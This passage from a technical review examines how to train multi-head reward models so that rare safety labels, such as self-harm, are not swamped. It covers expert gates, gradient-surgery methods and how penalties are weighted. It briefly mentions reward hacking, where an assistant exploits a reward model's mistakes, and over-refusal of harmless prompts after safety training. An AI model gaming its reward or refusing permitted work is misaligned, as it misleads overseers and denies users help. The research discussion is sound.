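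The inner layer comes closer to protecting a rare label than the outer gate does, because it keeps the qualities separate during training. Accuracy on role-play rose from 56% to 68% when Quan added these experts. But none of the labels was sparse, because another language model had compared the responses on every quality. Training the experts for one category took about eight times as long as training a single reward model, and scoring a response requires a separate pass for each expert because the adapters sit inside the backbone's layers.

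*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) uses experts to reduce reward hacking, in which an assistant raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. It copies the feed-forward layers of a language model into eight experts. One expert processes every token with a fixed weight, normally 0.75, and a gate divides the remaining 0.25 among two to six of the others. After training on ordinary comparisons, the method averages the experts' parameters into a single network, which avoids the 2.4-fold slowdown of running the experts separately.

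With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia backbone, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 55.2% on harmlessness comparisons and from 44.6% to 54.8% on helpfulness comparisons, relative to an ordinary reward model. With a smaller Qwen backbone, harmlessness accuracy rose from 38.6% to 50.8%, which is about chance. Neither result concerns separate labels, and merging the experts would remove any separation a rare label had gained.

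*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models for simulated robots on comparisons from many annotators who disagree. Its four experts are meant to capture different standards of judgement, but the gate takes only the robot's movements as input, not the annotator's identity. PrefMoE had the highest average result in each of three groups of tasks, although no method was best on every task.

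A gate that did read the annotator's identity would choose whose standards to apply to a response, but the model would still use one mixture to produce its single score, without a separate gate for each label. A gate that reads only the prompt also produces one mixture, so if a developer attached helpfulness and self-harm heads to it, both would receive the experts in the same proportions.

### What separation cost the main objective

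*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained five linear experts on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, using comparisons from online forums. A gate reads the prompt and sets the weight of each expert. Without further measures, the gate gave all five experts almost equal weight on every prompt. This is the opposite of the collapse at Kuaishou, but it also leaves the experts without distinct roles.

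The researchers then added three terms to the loss. The first rewards the gate for choosing few experts per prompt, the second rewards it for using all experts equally often overall, and the third penalises experts whose scores are correlated. With these terms, each expert specialised in a subject. Of the 50 test prompts that most strongly activated an expert, 84.8% belonged to its main subject, up from 60.8%. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a single head. The fall was concentrated in two broad subjects where the gate often failed to choose the best expert.

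The loss term that encourages equal use of the experts would discourage any expert from specialising in a rare harm. Suppose one of five experts handled only the 1% of prompts that concern self-harm, and the other four divided the rest equally. With the weight that Wang, Mu and colleagues use, this would add 0.056 to the loss compared with equal use. Reducing the preference loss on those prompts from 0.69, the value for guessing, to zero would lower the overall loss by only 0.007. Training would therefore favour an expert that covers self-harm together with more common subjects. PrefMoE has a similar term with a much smaller weight, and a 1% specialist among its four experts would add only 0.0008.

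Specialised experts made the model easier to adapt. With 50 examples of a new preference, retraining only the gate raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points when the experts were not specialised. Fifty labels can therefore be enough to find a better mixture of existing experts. They would help with self-harm only if one of those experts already responded to it, because retraining the gate does not give the experts new features.

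Wang, Mu and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts reward models as largely unexplored. There appears to be no published test of MMoE on rare harm labels in a language-model reward model. A fair test would compare MMoE with separate heads of the same total size, because separate experts beat gated ones at Kuaishou but also had more parameters. It would also need far more than ten positive test examples to detect a difference in recall.

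A developer can check whether the gates have separated two labels without any positive test examples, by recording the average gate weights and the size of each head's gradient on each expert. If the helpfulness gate still gives a weight of 0.3 to the expert that the self-harm head uses most, helpfulness supplies about 97% of that expert's gradient at the ratio of 100 to 1, and the gates have not separated the two labels.

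## Resolving conflicts between gradients

Gates separate the labels only above the backbone. Inside the backbone, every loss still changes the same parameters, so a change that improves one score can make another worse. Some training methods check for such conflicts at every step and alter the combined gradient to reduce them.

### When two gradients conflict

Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the helpfulness loss on the shared parameters and $g_2$ the gradient of the self-harm loss. Training moves the parameters by $-\eta d$, where $d$ is the update and $\eta$ the step size. For a small step, the loss of head $k$ falls by about

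$$L_k(\theta) - L_k(\theta - \eta d) \approx \eta\, g_k^\top d$$

The inner product $g_k^\top d$ is head $k$'s first-order progress, and if it is negative, that head's loss rises. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when $g_1^\top g_2 < 0$, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

Suppose the backbone has only two parameters, and the gradients are $g_1 = (10, 0)$ for the main loss and $g_2 = (-0.3, 0.4)$ for the rare self-harm loss. Their inner product is −3 and their cosine is −0.6. The plain sum is $(9.7, 0.4)$, whose inner product is 97 with $g_1$ and −2.75 with $g_2$, so a small descent step using the sum lowers the main loss but raises the self-harm loss.

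It rises because the main gradient is 20 times as long as the rare one. If the rare gradient had the same direction but a length of 10, it would be $(-6, 8)$. The sum would then be $(4, 8)$, and both losses would fall at the same rate of 40 despite the conflict. With two heads, the plain sum raises the rare loss only when

$$\|g_2\| < \|g_1\|\,|\cos\phi|$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between two conflicting gradients. In the invented data set, the helpfulness gradient was roughly 100 times the self-harm gradient, even with ratings on a 0-to-1 scale. At that ratio, any cosine below −0.01 is enough to raise the self-harm loss.

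### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, is short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of each head's loss on the shared parameters.
2. For each head $i$, go through the other heads $j$ in random order. If the current version of $g_i$ has a negative inner product with the original $g_j$, replace it:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

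3. Add up the modified gradients and pass the sum to the usual optimiser.

The replacement removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$. In the example, the main gradient becomes $(6.4, 4.8)$, the rare one becomes $(0, 0.4)$, and the update is $(6.4, 5.2)$. Progress on the rare loss rises to 0.16, and progress on the main loss falls from 97 to 64.

For two conflicting heads, the progress on each loss works out as

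$$g_k^\top d = \|g_k\|^2 \sin^2\phi$$

Each head therefore makes 64% of the progress it would make with its own gradient alone. The reduction in progress on the main objective depends on the angle between the gradients, not on the length of the rare gradient. The reduction is 1% at a cosine of −0.1 and 81% at −0.9.

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad with a small enough step size either minimises the sum of two convex losses or stops at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy.

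### MGDA and CAGrad

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$d = \sum_k w_k g_k, \qquad w = \arg\min_{w_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k w_k = 1} \Big\|\sum_k w_k g_k\Big\|^2$$

If the vector MGDA finds is not zero, a small step along it lowers every loss. In the example, MGDA gives the rare gradient 97% of the weight. The update is about $(0.015, 0.39)$, and both losses fall at a rate of 0.15. This update is almost perpendicular to the main gradient, so even if it were scaled up to the length of the plain sum, the main loss would fall at a rate of 3.8, compared with 97 for the plain sum.

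*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) points out that practical versions of MGDA rescale the gradients first. Scaling both gradients in the example to a length of 1 would give the update $(0.2, 0.4)$, which is 63 degrees from the main gradient instead of 88.

MGDA stops when the shortest weighted average of the heads' gradients is zero, which happens whenever any one head's gradient is zero. Without rescaling, a self-harm head that has memorised its fifty positives would therefore almost halt helpfulness training. So would a head that gives every response the same score, since it passes almost no gradient to the backbone. MGDA also has to leave out any head that has no labels in a batch.

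Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, keep the update close to the average gradient $g_0$. Their method, CAGrad, solves

$$\max_d\ \min_k\ g_k^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|, \qquad 0 \le c < 1$$

CAGrad picks the update that gives the most progress to the head making the least, within a distance from the average gradient set by $c$. With $c = 0$ this is ordinary training, and as $c$ grows large the update's direction approaches MGDA's. CAGrad finds the update by solving an equivalent problem with one unknown per head, so the size of the backbone does not matter for this step. Liu and colleagues prove that with $c$ below 1 the method still converges to a stationary point of the average loss, a guarantee that MGDA and PCGrad lack.

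The table compares the updates in the example. It shows the CAGrad updates doubled, because CAGrad starts from the average of the two gradients rather than their sum.

| Method | Update | Main progress | Rare progress | Weight on the rare loss relative to the main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (9.7, 0.4) | 97 | −2.75 | 1 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (6.8, 4.3) | 68 | −0.32 | 10.7 |
| PCGrad | (6.4, 5.2) | 64 | 0.16 | 12.6 |
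| CAGrad, $c = 0.8$ | (5.0, 6.6) | 50 | 1.13 | 16.5 |
| MGDA | (0.015, 0.39) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 31.7 |

CAGrad with $c = 0.5$ still raises the rare loss a little. In this example $c$ has to exceed 0.57 before the loss falls.

The last column is possible because every update in the table is a weighted sum of the two original gradients. PCGrad's update, for instance, is $1.03\,g_1 + 13\,g_2$. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad is always equivalent to rescaling the losses by factors that change at every step. In the example, a fixed head weight above 12 on the self-harm loss would also have stopped that loss from rising. Any advantage of the gradient methods must therefore come from adapting the weight at each step or from saving the developer the work of finding a fixed one.

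### A small gradient without a conflict

PCGrad does not help a rare label whose gradient is small but does not conflict with the main gradient. Suppose the main gradient is $(10, 0)$ and the rare one is $(0, 0.5)$. Their inner product is zero, so PCGrad returns the plain sum, $(10, 0.5)$. The main loss then falls at a rate of 100 and the rare loss at 0.25. If training also caps the gradient's length at 1, both rates shrink to about a tenth, leaving the rare loss falling at only 0.025. The rare gradient alone has length 0.5, so the cap would not have affected it.

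CAGrad does change the update in this case, because it targets the head with the least progress whether or not the gradients conflict. With $c = 0.5$, its update, doubled as before, is $(10, 5.5)$. This update is longer, and it raises rare progress from 0.25 to 2.75 while main progress stays at 100. Giving the rare head a weight of 11 would produce the same result.

### Batches without a positive

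The example treats $g_2$ as the true gradient of the self-harm loss, but a training program sees only one batch at a time. With a coverage of 5% and a positive rate of 1%, one response in 2,000 is a labelled positive. A random batch of 256 has about 13 self-harm labels, and the chance that at least one is positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{256} \approx 12\%$$

In the other 88% of batches, every self-harm label is negative, and the self-harm gradient only lowers the predicted risk. If the head predicts a 1% risk for every response, the small gradients from negatives and the large ones from positives cancel on average over many batches, but not within a single batch.

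This makes PCGrad's protection uneven. Suppose the helpfulness gradient changes the backbone so that the self-harm head scores every response as safer, which would hide real harms. It agrees with the self-harm gradient in batches without a positive and conflicts with it mainly in batches that have one, so PCGrad corrects it in about one batch in eight. If the helpfulness gradient instead raises the risk scores, it conflicts with the self-harm gradient in the other seven, and PCGrad reduces progress on helpfulness in each of them.

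PCGrad removes as much from the main gradient for thirteen easy negatives as for one missed positive at the same angle, even though the negatives produce a much shorter gradient. When the conflict comes from easy negatives, PCGrad mostly preserves the tendency to answer "safe". MGDA has a similar problem because it gives the most weight to short gradients, and the self-harm gradient is shortest in batches where all the labels are easy negatives.

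Larger batches help only at sizes that are rarely practical. A batch needs about 6,000 responses to have a 95% chance of containing at least one positive, and at that size a pass through the 100,000 responses has only 17 training steps.

### Reserving a place for a positive

A stratified batch contains a fixed number of examples of each kind. The developer could reserve one of the 256 places for a self-harm positive and fill the rest from the other responses. The developer would then give the reserved example a weight of 0.128, the average number of positives in a random batch, to keep the average gradient unchanged.

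Each batch then has one positive and about 13 negatives. When the head predicts a 1% risk for every response, the gradients from the positive and the negatives cancel in any change that raises or lowers all scores together. The remaining gradient reflects the difference between the features of the positive and those of the negatives, which the head needs to learn. The conflict test then compares the helpfulness gradient with a gradient that contains information about harm, although that information comes from a single response.

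One pass has 391 batches, so with one place reserved in each, each of the fifty positives would appear about eight times instead of once. Reserving eight places per batch would raise that to 63 times, with the same risk of memorisation as any other oversampling. The small weight limits how far each appearance moves the model, but it does not add new examples. The reserved response's helpfulness rating should get the same weight of 0.128, or the helpfulness head will train too much on conversations about self-harm.

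### Averaging gradients over steps

Another way to get positives into the comparison is to keep a running average of the rare head's gradient:

$$\bar g_2 \leftarrow \beta\,\bar g_2 + (1-\beta)\,g_2$$

The program tests for conflict against the running average $\bar g_2$ instead of $g_2$. With $\beta = 0.9$, the average covers roughly the last ten batches, and 28% of ten-batch stretches contain no positive. With $\beta = 0.99$, it covers roughly 100 batches and 13 positives. But 100 batches are a quarter of a pass through the data, so some of the averaged gradients were computed on an earlier version of the backbone. The average also takes as much memory as the backbone, about 16 gigabytes per head for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each.

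*Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, describes MoCo, a method that uses tracking variables to correct biased gradient directions. The paper lists results on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with two tasks, as the average percentage by which a shared model performs worse than separately trained ones. The shortfall was 9.9% for MoCo, 11.6% for CAGrad and 18.2% for PCGrad. The test did not involve rare positives.

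A developer can also measure the conflict occasionally on all the labels. Computing the self-harm gradient over all 5,000 checked responses once every 100 steps would add about 20% to the number of responses processed, and using all fifty positives would remove the noise from batch sampling. If the cosine between the self-harm and helpfulness gradients is positive, there is no conflict to remove. If it is negative, the self-harm loss stops rising once the head weight exceeds $\|g_1\|\,|\cos\phi| / \|g_2\|$, which is 12 in the two-parameter example.

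### One backward pass per head

Ordinary training adds up the losses and runs one backward pass through the backbone to get the gradient of the total. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad need a separate gradient for each head. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, a common estimate, these methods use 1.7 times as much compute per step as ordinary training for two heads and 13 times as much for 19 heads.

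The measured slowdown from these methods varies widely. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than a plain sum on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, but only 30% slower on the two Cityscapes tasks. In translation experiments with two languages, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues found that MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second (*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, 2022).

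Liu and colleagues save time by computing separate gradients for a random subset of tasks and treating the others as one group. With 50 robot tasks and a subset of eight, an update took 11.4 seconds, compared with 27.8 for full CAGrad and 59.8 for PCGrad. In a reward model, a random subset would often leave the self-harm head in the combined group. Two fixed groups, one for the quality ratings and one for the harms, would need two backward passes per step, but a common harm could dominate the harm group's gradient.

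Some methods save more time by using the gradient with respect to the backbone's final features instead of its parameters. On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues found that this made MGDA and two similar methods only 1.05 to 2.4 times as slow as a plain sum. Sparse labels make this shortcut less reliable because the feature gradient has separate entries for each response, and these are zero where the label is missing. An inner product between two heads' gradients therefore counts only responses that have both labels. If annotators rated one set of responses for helpfulness and checked a separate set for self-harm, the inner product would always be zero, and the method would detect no conflict even if the two losses pulled the backbone's parameters in opposite directions.

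### The results that made the methods popular

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on image classification and simulated robot tasks. For image classification, they divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks. A shared network trained with PCGrad classified 71% of images correctly, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a more elaborate architecture raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On the robot tasks, shared policies trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in one collection and about 70% of the 50 in another, while those trained without it learned fewer than half. Separate agents eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller collection and 15 million more on the larger one.

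They also tested the two parts of the correction separately. Changing only the gradient's length worked about as well as GradNorm, which balances gradient lengths through the head weights. Changing only its direction worked better, and changing both worked best.

CAGrad improved on these results. On the ten robot tasks, its average success rate was 83%, compared with 72% for PCGrad and 49% for ordinary shared training. On the 50 tasks, CAGrad scored 52% and PCGrad 50%.

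Liu and colleagues also combined the methods with uncertainty weighting, which learns the head weights from the size of each loss. The next table gives the average shortfall on Cityscapes relative to separate models.

| Method | Equal weights | Uncertainty weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 22.6% | 9.5% |
| PCGrad | 18.3% | 7.3% |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.4$ | 11.6% | 9.1% |

Changing the weights of the plain sum reduced the shortfall more than replacing the sum with CAGrad did. With learned weights, the three methods were within about two points of each other. Much of CAGrad's apparent benefit on this data set therefore came from correcting poorly chosen weights.

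The closest test of sparse labels trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only 500 labelled images, plus two label-free losses computed on the remaining training images. CAGrad raised classification accuracy from 67.1% to 68.3%. PCGrad reached 67.5%, a gain within its margin of error. MGDA lowered accuracy to 49.3% because it neglected the classification task. Although labels were sparse, none of the ten classes was rare.

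### Weighted sums that do as well

Kurin and colleagues compared the gradient methods with a plain sum in which every task has the same weight. Every method could use the same standard remedies for overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters, dropout and early stopping. No gradient method consistently beat the plain sum on two-digit images, CelebA, Cityscapes or the robot tasks. For the robot tasks, they also stabilised training by normalising rewards and storing more past experience. The plain sum then matched PCGrad on the ten-task collection, while PCGrad's average on the 50 tasks was slightly but not significantly higher. One run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

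Methods that resolve gradient conflicts, such as PCGrad and MGDA, may help mainly by reducing overfitting. Both can stop before the total loss reaches its minimum, and the random order in which PCGrad processes tasks adds noise when there are more than two. On CelebA without explicit regularisation, minimising the plain sum of the task losses quickly drove the training losses close to their minimum, as did most of the gradient methods, so conflicts had not prevented the network from fitting its training data. The gradient methods differed only in that they began to overfit later.

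If this explanation is right, early stopping and a penalty on large parameters would be simpler remedies to try first for a head with fifty positives. A large backbone can probably fit those positives whatever the method, and the harder problem is recognising new ones.

Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with tuned weights. They trained small models to translate English into French and one other language. They tested nine values for French's share of each batch, from 10% to 90%, at six learning rates each, for 54 runs per language pair. For Chinese and German, a weighted sum reached every trade-off that the gradient methods produced. The weights that the gradient methods chose hardly changed during most runs, so they were in effect fixed.

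Romanian is the closest case to a rare label, with about 610,000 training sentences against 41 million for French. The gradient methods settled near equal weights for the two languages and did clearly worse on new text than the best weighted sum, with weights of about 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French. On the training data, their results again lay on the same trade-off curve as those of the weighted sums. Giving the small data set too much weight apparently led the model to overfit it. This counts against the assumption that giving a small label more influence improves performance on it, although 610,000 sentences are far more than fifty positives.

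Using the extra computation for a larger model worked better. A translation model with four times as many layers, trained with a weighted sum, improved performance in both languages at once. It ran at 5.5 steps per second, slightly faster than the small model with MGDA.

Part of the disagreement with the original papers comes from tuning. Earlier studies reported average errors from 8.7% to 10.0% for PCGrad on CelebA. That range is much wider than the gap between PCGrad (9.35%) and a weighted sum (9.23%) in Xin and colleagues' own tests. In a simulation with coarse searches over three learning rates, the choice of grid caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed. Repeating a run with several seeds can therefore make a difference look reliable when a badly chosen learning rate caused it.

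Weighted sums compare less favourably when a developer can't tune the weights. A validation set with ten self-harm positives can hardly rank five settings, let alone 54. PCGrad has no setting of its own to tune, but this is an advantage only if its per-batch gradients are informative. With random batches, 88% of these gradients carry no information from positives, so a developer would need stratified batches or averaging to benefit.

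### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

When the task losses are convex, a weighted sum of them can reach any best possible trade-off, meaning any model that cannot improve on one task without getting worse on another, given the right weights. Neural network losses are not convex, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) shows that weighted sums can then miss some of these trade-offs and are especially likely to miss the balanced ones.

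Hu and colleagues' proof covers linear networks with fewer shared features than tasks. In an experiment, one shared feature had to predict the torques of three robot arms. They trained models with 100,000 random sets of weights on the task losses, and most of the models did well on only one or two of the arms. MGDA found a balanced solution that none of the weighted sums had reached.

With one shared feature, weighted sums reach every trade-off if reversing the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two negatively correlated. Two tasks, such as helpfulness and a single harm, always meet this condition, but three may not. Suppose helpfulness rises with correctness and correctness rises with harmlessness, but helpfulness falls as harmlessness rises. Reversing helpfulness or harmlessness makes that last pair positive but another pair negative, and reversing correctness makes all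 three pairs negative.

When a linear network has at least as many shared features as tasks, one model can be the best for all of them, and training with any positive task weights will find it. Hu and colleagues say that the same holds for nonlinear networks that are wide enough. A reward model with 4,096 features and 19 heads has far more features than tasks at the final layer, so their result for narrower networks probably has little bearing on it. That result would matter more for a small model shared by many scores.

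### Conflict or imbalance

Zhou and colleagues argue that the difference in gradient length matters more than the conflict. The two-parameter example supports this, since both losses fell when the two gradients had equal lengths. Yu and colleagues had also written that conflict does damage when it coincides with very different gradient lengths and high curvature, but not on its own. High curvature means that gradients change quickly as the parameters move.

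To separate the effects of gradient length and direction, Zhou and colleagues applied PCGrad, CAGrad and MGDA on Cityscapes at only some training steps. In one set of runs, they applied each method only when the ratio of the longest gradient to the shortest exceeded a threshold between 1.5 and 4. All three methods did better at some of these thresholds than when applied at every step. In the other set, they applied each method only when the cosine between the gradients was below a threshold between −0.1 and −0.7, and only MGDA improved. Both sets tried four thresholds, so the difference between them isn't explained by one having more chances to find a good result. The evidence still comes from one data set with two tasks.

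Their own method, IMGrad, moves between CAGrad and MGDA according to how unequal the gradients are. It had a shortfall of 6.6% on Cityscapes and a success rate of 93% on the ten robot tasks, ten points above CAGrad. However, the plain sum in the Cityscapes comparison used equal weights and had a shortfall of 22.6%, far above the 9.5% that Liu and colleagues obtained with learned weights. On CelebA, drawing the task weights at random gave a shortfall of 1.5%, almost as low as IMGrad's 1.3% and well below PCGrad's 3.2%. Random weights address neither conflict nor imbalance, so that result fits Kurin and colleagues' explanation better.

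If imbalance is the main problem, a head weight addresses it directly and without extra backward passes. A rule that estimates the imbalance from each batch has the same difficulty with rare labels as PCGrad. Most batches contain no self-harm positives, so the self-harm gradient is small in them, and its size there is a poor measure of how much the head should be upweighted.

### Gradient surgery on parts of a language model

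In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied PCGrad to language models during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, general chat and instruction following, with about 8,000 prompts for each. An existing reward model scored the chat responses, and fixed rules scored the others.

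Training the Qwen model on one domain after another caused interference. Training on mathematics after chat sharply reduced the model's chat ability, while the reverse order did less damage. Mixing the two domains in every batch also produced a model that did worse than models trained on a single domain. Even with 90% mathematics prompts, it did worse at mathematics than a model trained on mathematics alone. In the Llama model, the gradients for chat and mathematics differed in length and often conflicted.

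Modular Gradient Surgery runs the conflict test and the projection separately in each module of the network instead of once for the whole gradient. It raised the average score by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen over ordinary mixed training. It also gave stronger and more balanced results than PCGrad applied to the whole gradient. Cai and colleagues report that the overhead is negligible in their parallel training set-up.

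The two versions can differ when gradients conflict in only one module. Suppose one module has the gradients from the earlier example, $(10, 0)$ and $(-0.3, 0.4)$, and a second module has $(0, 10)$ for the main loss and $(0, 0.5)$ for the rare one. The inner products are −3 and 5, which sum to 2, so the whole gradients do not conflict and PCGrad leaves them unchanged. The plain sum gives total progress of 202 on the main loss and 2.5 on the rare one. Modular surgery still corrects the first module, which raises rare progress to 5.4 and lowers main progress to 169. It can therefore help a rare label when ordinary PCGrad does nothing, but it also slows progress on the main loss when the rare loss was already falling.

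The experiments trained the assistant itself, not a reward model. Their three domains had similar amounts of data, and every response had a reward. A reward model with fifty self-harm positives would have to run the same test in every module, using a self-harm gradient that comes only from harmless responses in seven out of eight batches.

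## What extra weight on safety does to the overall reward

Head weights, positive weights and gradient surgery all act while the reward model trains. Afterwards the developer still has to merge the scores into the single number that trains the assistant. One simple rule subtracts a penalty for each harm from the helpfulness score:

$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) - \sum_k \kappa_k\, p_k(x,y)$$

Here $\kappa_k$ is the combination weight of harm $k$, and $p_k$ is its predicted probability. A developer can change $\kappa_k$ without retraining the reward model. The training weights also affect the final reward, through $p_k$ and through the shared features used to compute $r_{\text{help}}$.

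### From a risk score to a reward

Suppose two ordinary answers to a question about insomnia have true self-harm risks of 1% and 0.1%, and the riskier one is 0.5 points more helpful. If the self-harm head predicts these risks accurately and its combination weight is 2, the penalties differ by 0.02, so the more helpful answer gets a reward 0.48 higher. A head trained with a weight of 99 on positive examples scores the same answers at 50% and 9%, because the weight raises every logit by 4.60. The penalties then differ by 0.82, and the more helpful answer gets a reward 0.32 lower. The assistant therefore learns to avoid the more helpful answer, even though neither answer is dangerous.

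At high risks, the same shift makes the penalty too weak.

| True risks | Scores with a positive weight of 99 | Difference in penalty, true risks | Difference in penalty, shifted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 50% and 9% | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 50% and 10% | 99% and 92% | 0.80 | 0.15 |

If the riskier answer in the second row is also 0.5 points more helpful, it should still get the lower overall reward, but the shifted scores give it the higher one. A positive weight meant to make the reward more cautious can therefore penalise harmless answers heavily while leaving little difference between the rewards for a dangerous answer and a doubtful one.

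Subtracting 4.60 from each logit removes both errors if the weight still has its full effect at the end of training. A developer who wants more protection can then raise the combination weight $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 20$, the difference in penalty is 0.18 in the first row and 8 in the second. Choosing $\kappa$ requires a judgement about how much harm matters. With helpfulness on a 0-to-4 scale and $\kappa = 2$, an answer that certainly encourages self-harm but has a helpfulness score of 4 still gets a higher overall reward than a harmless answer with a helpfulness score of 1.5. Preventing this for every pair requires $\kappa$ above 4.

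Penalising the logit instead of the probability also avoids the shift, because a constant added to every response's logit cancels when responses are compared. But the logits for risks of 1% and 0.1% differ by 2.3, about as much as the logits for risks of 50% and 9%. A trivial difference between two safe answers would therefore change the reward about as much as a serious difference between two risky ones.

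### Damage that the correction leaves in place

Correcting the probabilities does not repair the helpfulness score, which depends on features that the weighted self-harm loss has changed. Let $D$ be the amount by which the helpfulness head scores a good answer to a harmless question above a refusal. A training step on the self-harm loss, with gradient $g_s$ and head weight $\lambda$, changes this lead by about

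$$\Delta D \approx -\eta\,\lambda\, g_s^\top \nabla_\theta D$$

If the inner product is positive, the lead shrinks, and doubling the head weight makes it shrink twice as fast. Setting the combination weight to zero afterwards would not restore the lead.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar proof for fine-tuning the assistant itself. For a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, let $m$ be the loss on the helpful answer minus the loss on a refusal, so that a larger $m$ means a stronger tendency to refuse. After a step on harmful examples with average gradient $\bar g$,

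$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar g \big\rangle$$

The tendency to refuse grows when $\bar g$ aligns more closely with the gradient for refusing the harmless prompt than with the gradient for answering it. The formula describes one small step, and later steps on helpful answers can reverse the change. In a reward model, helpfulness ratings for harmless questions about sensitive subjects counteract this shift toward refusal, so removing them to make room for safety data risks leaving the shift uncorrected.

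### ArmoRM's gate

A fixed combination weight applies the same penalty to a question about algebra and a question about overdoses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered this too rigid and gave ArmoRM a gate that sets the combination weights for each prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y) - b_k\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

The gate is a small network with three hidden layers. It takes the backbone's features at the end of the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot cancel that bias, so the developers subtract a multiple $b_k$ of the verbosity score from each. They choose $b_k$ so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. They then train the gate on comparisons, with the backbone and the 19 heads frozen.

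The RewardBench results compare ArmoRM with the single-score Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone.

| Model | Overall | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM with gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

Safety rose by 4.4 points and easy chat fell by 2.5. A heavier safety weight may explain both changes, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. ArmoRM also has a correction for verbosity and new heads trained on hundreds of thousands of ratings. Its gate was trained on ten collections of comparisons, including a safety collection and 157,000 pairs from a separate helpfulness and harmlessness data set. The paper has no version with the same heads and fixed weights. The backbone was frozen, so damaged features cannot explain the loss on easy chat. The gains may also be specific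 to RewardBench, since the original single head did better than ArmoRM on average in the later tests in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

The gate sets the safety weight from the prompt alone, so it can give safety too little weight when a rare harm appears only in the response. If a user asks for diet tips and the response encourages starvation, the gate's input is only a question about food. Suppose it gives safety a weight of 0.02. A fall in the safety score from 1 to 0 then lowers the overall reward by 0.02, and a slightly better style score can outweigh that. The gate also learns when safety matters from pairs in which safety decided the preference, and few of those pairs involve any given rare harm. A minimum safety weight would limit both problems.

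### Weights from the spread of the ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, come closer to isolating the combination weights. They chose ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with one head per rule. Each head's combination weight depends on the entropy $H_k$ of its ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale:

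$$\kappa_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

The rule is based on the correlation between entropy and accuracy in predicting human preferences, which across the ten rules was −0.84 on one data set and −0.96 on another. The suggested explanation is that evenly spread ratings resemble guessing. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks for different ways of combining the heads.

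| Combination weights | Questions to decline | Harmless prompts with alarming words | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Gate like ArmoRM's | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Entropy | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

Entropy weights beat equal weights by 12.5 points on questions that an assistant should decline, without losing accuracy on harmless prompts. The gate did slightly better on the harmless prompts but worse on the questions to decline. With another backbone, entropy weights raised the overall safety score from 77.7 to 83.1. All the heads score safety rules and the tests cover only safety, so the effect of these weights on ordinary helpfulness is untested.

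Entropy measures how varied the ratings are, not how informative they are. A rule against a rare harm, which 99% of responses satisfy, has an entropy of about 0.06, and a rule with five equally common scores has 1.61. With $\tau = 2$, the first rule gets 2.2 times the weight of the second, whether or not its ratings are right. A judge that flags 1% of responses at random would get 1.4 times the weight of a perfect judge of a harm that occurs in half of them. The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows that a rule gets almost no weight if it doesn't rate better responses higher, but evenly spread ratings can still track preferences perfectly.

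### When a safety score lowers the reward for a good answer

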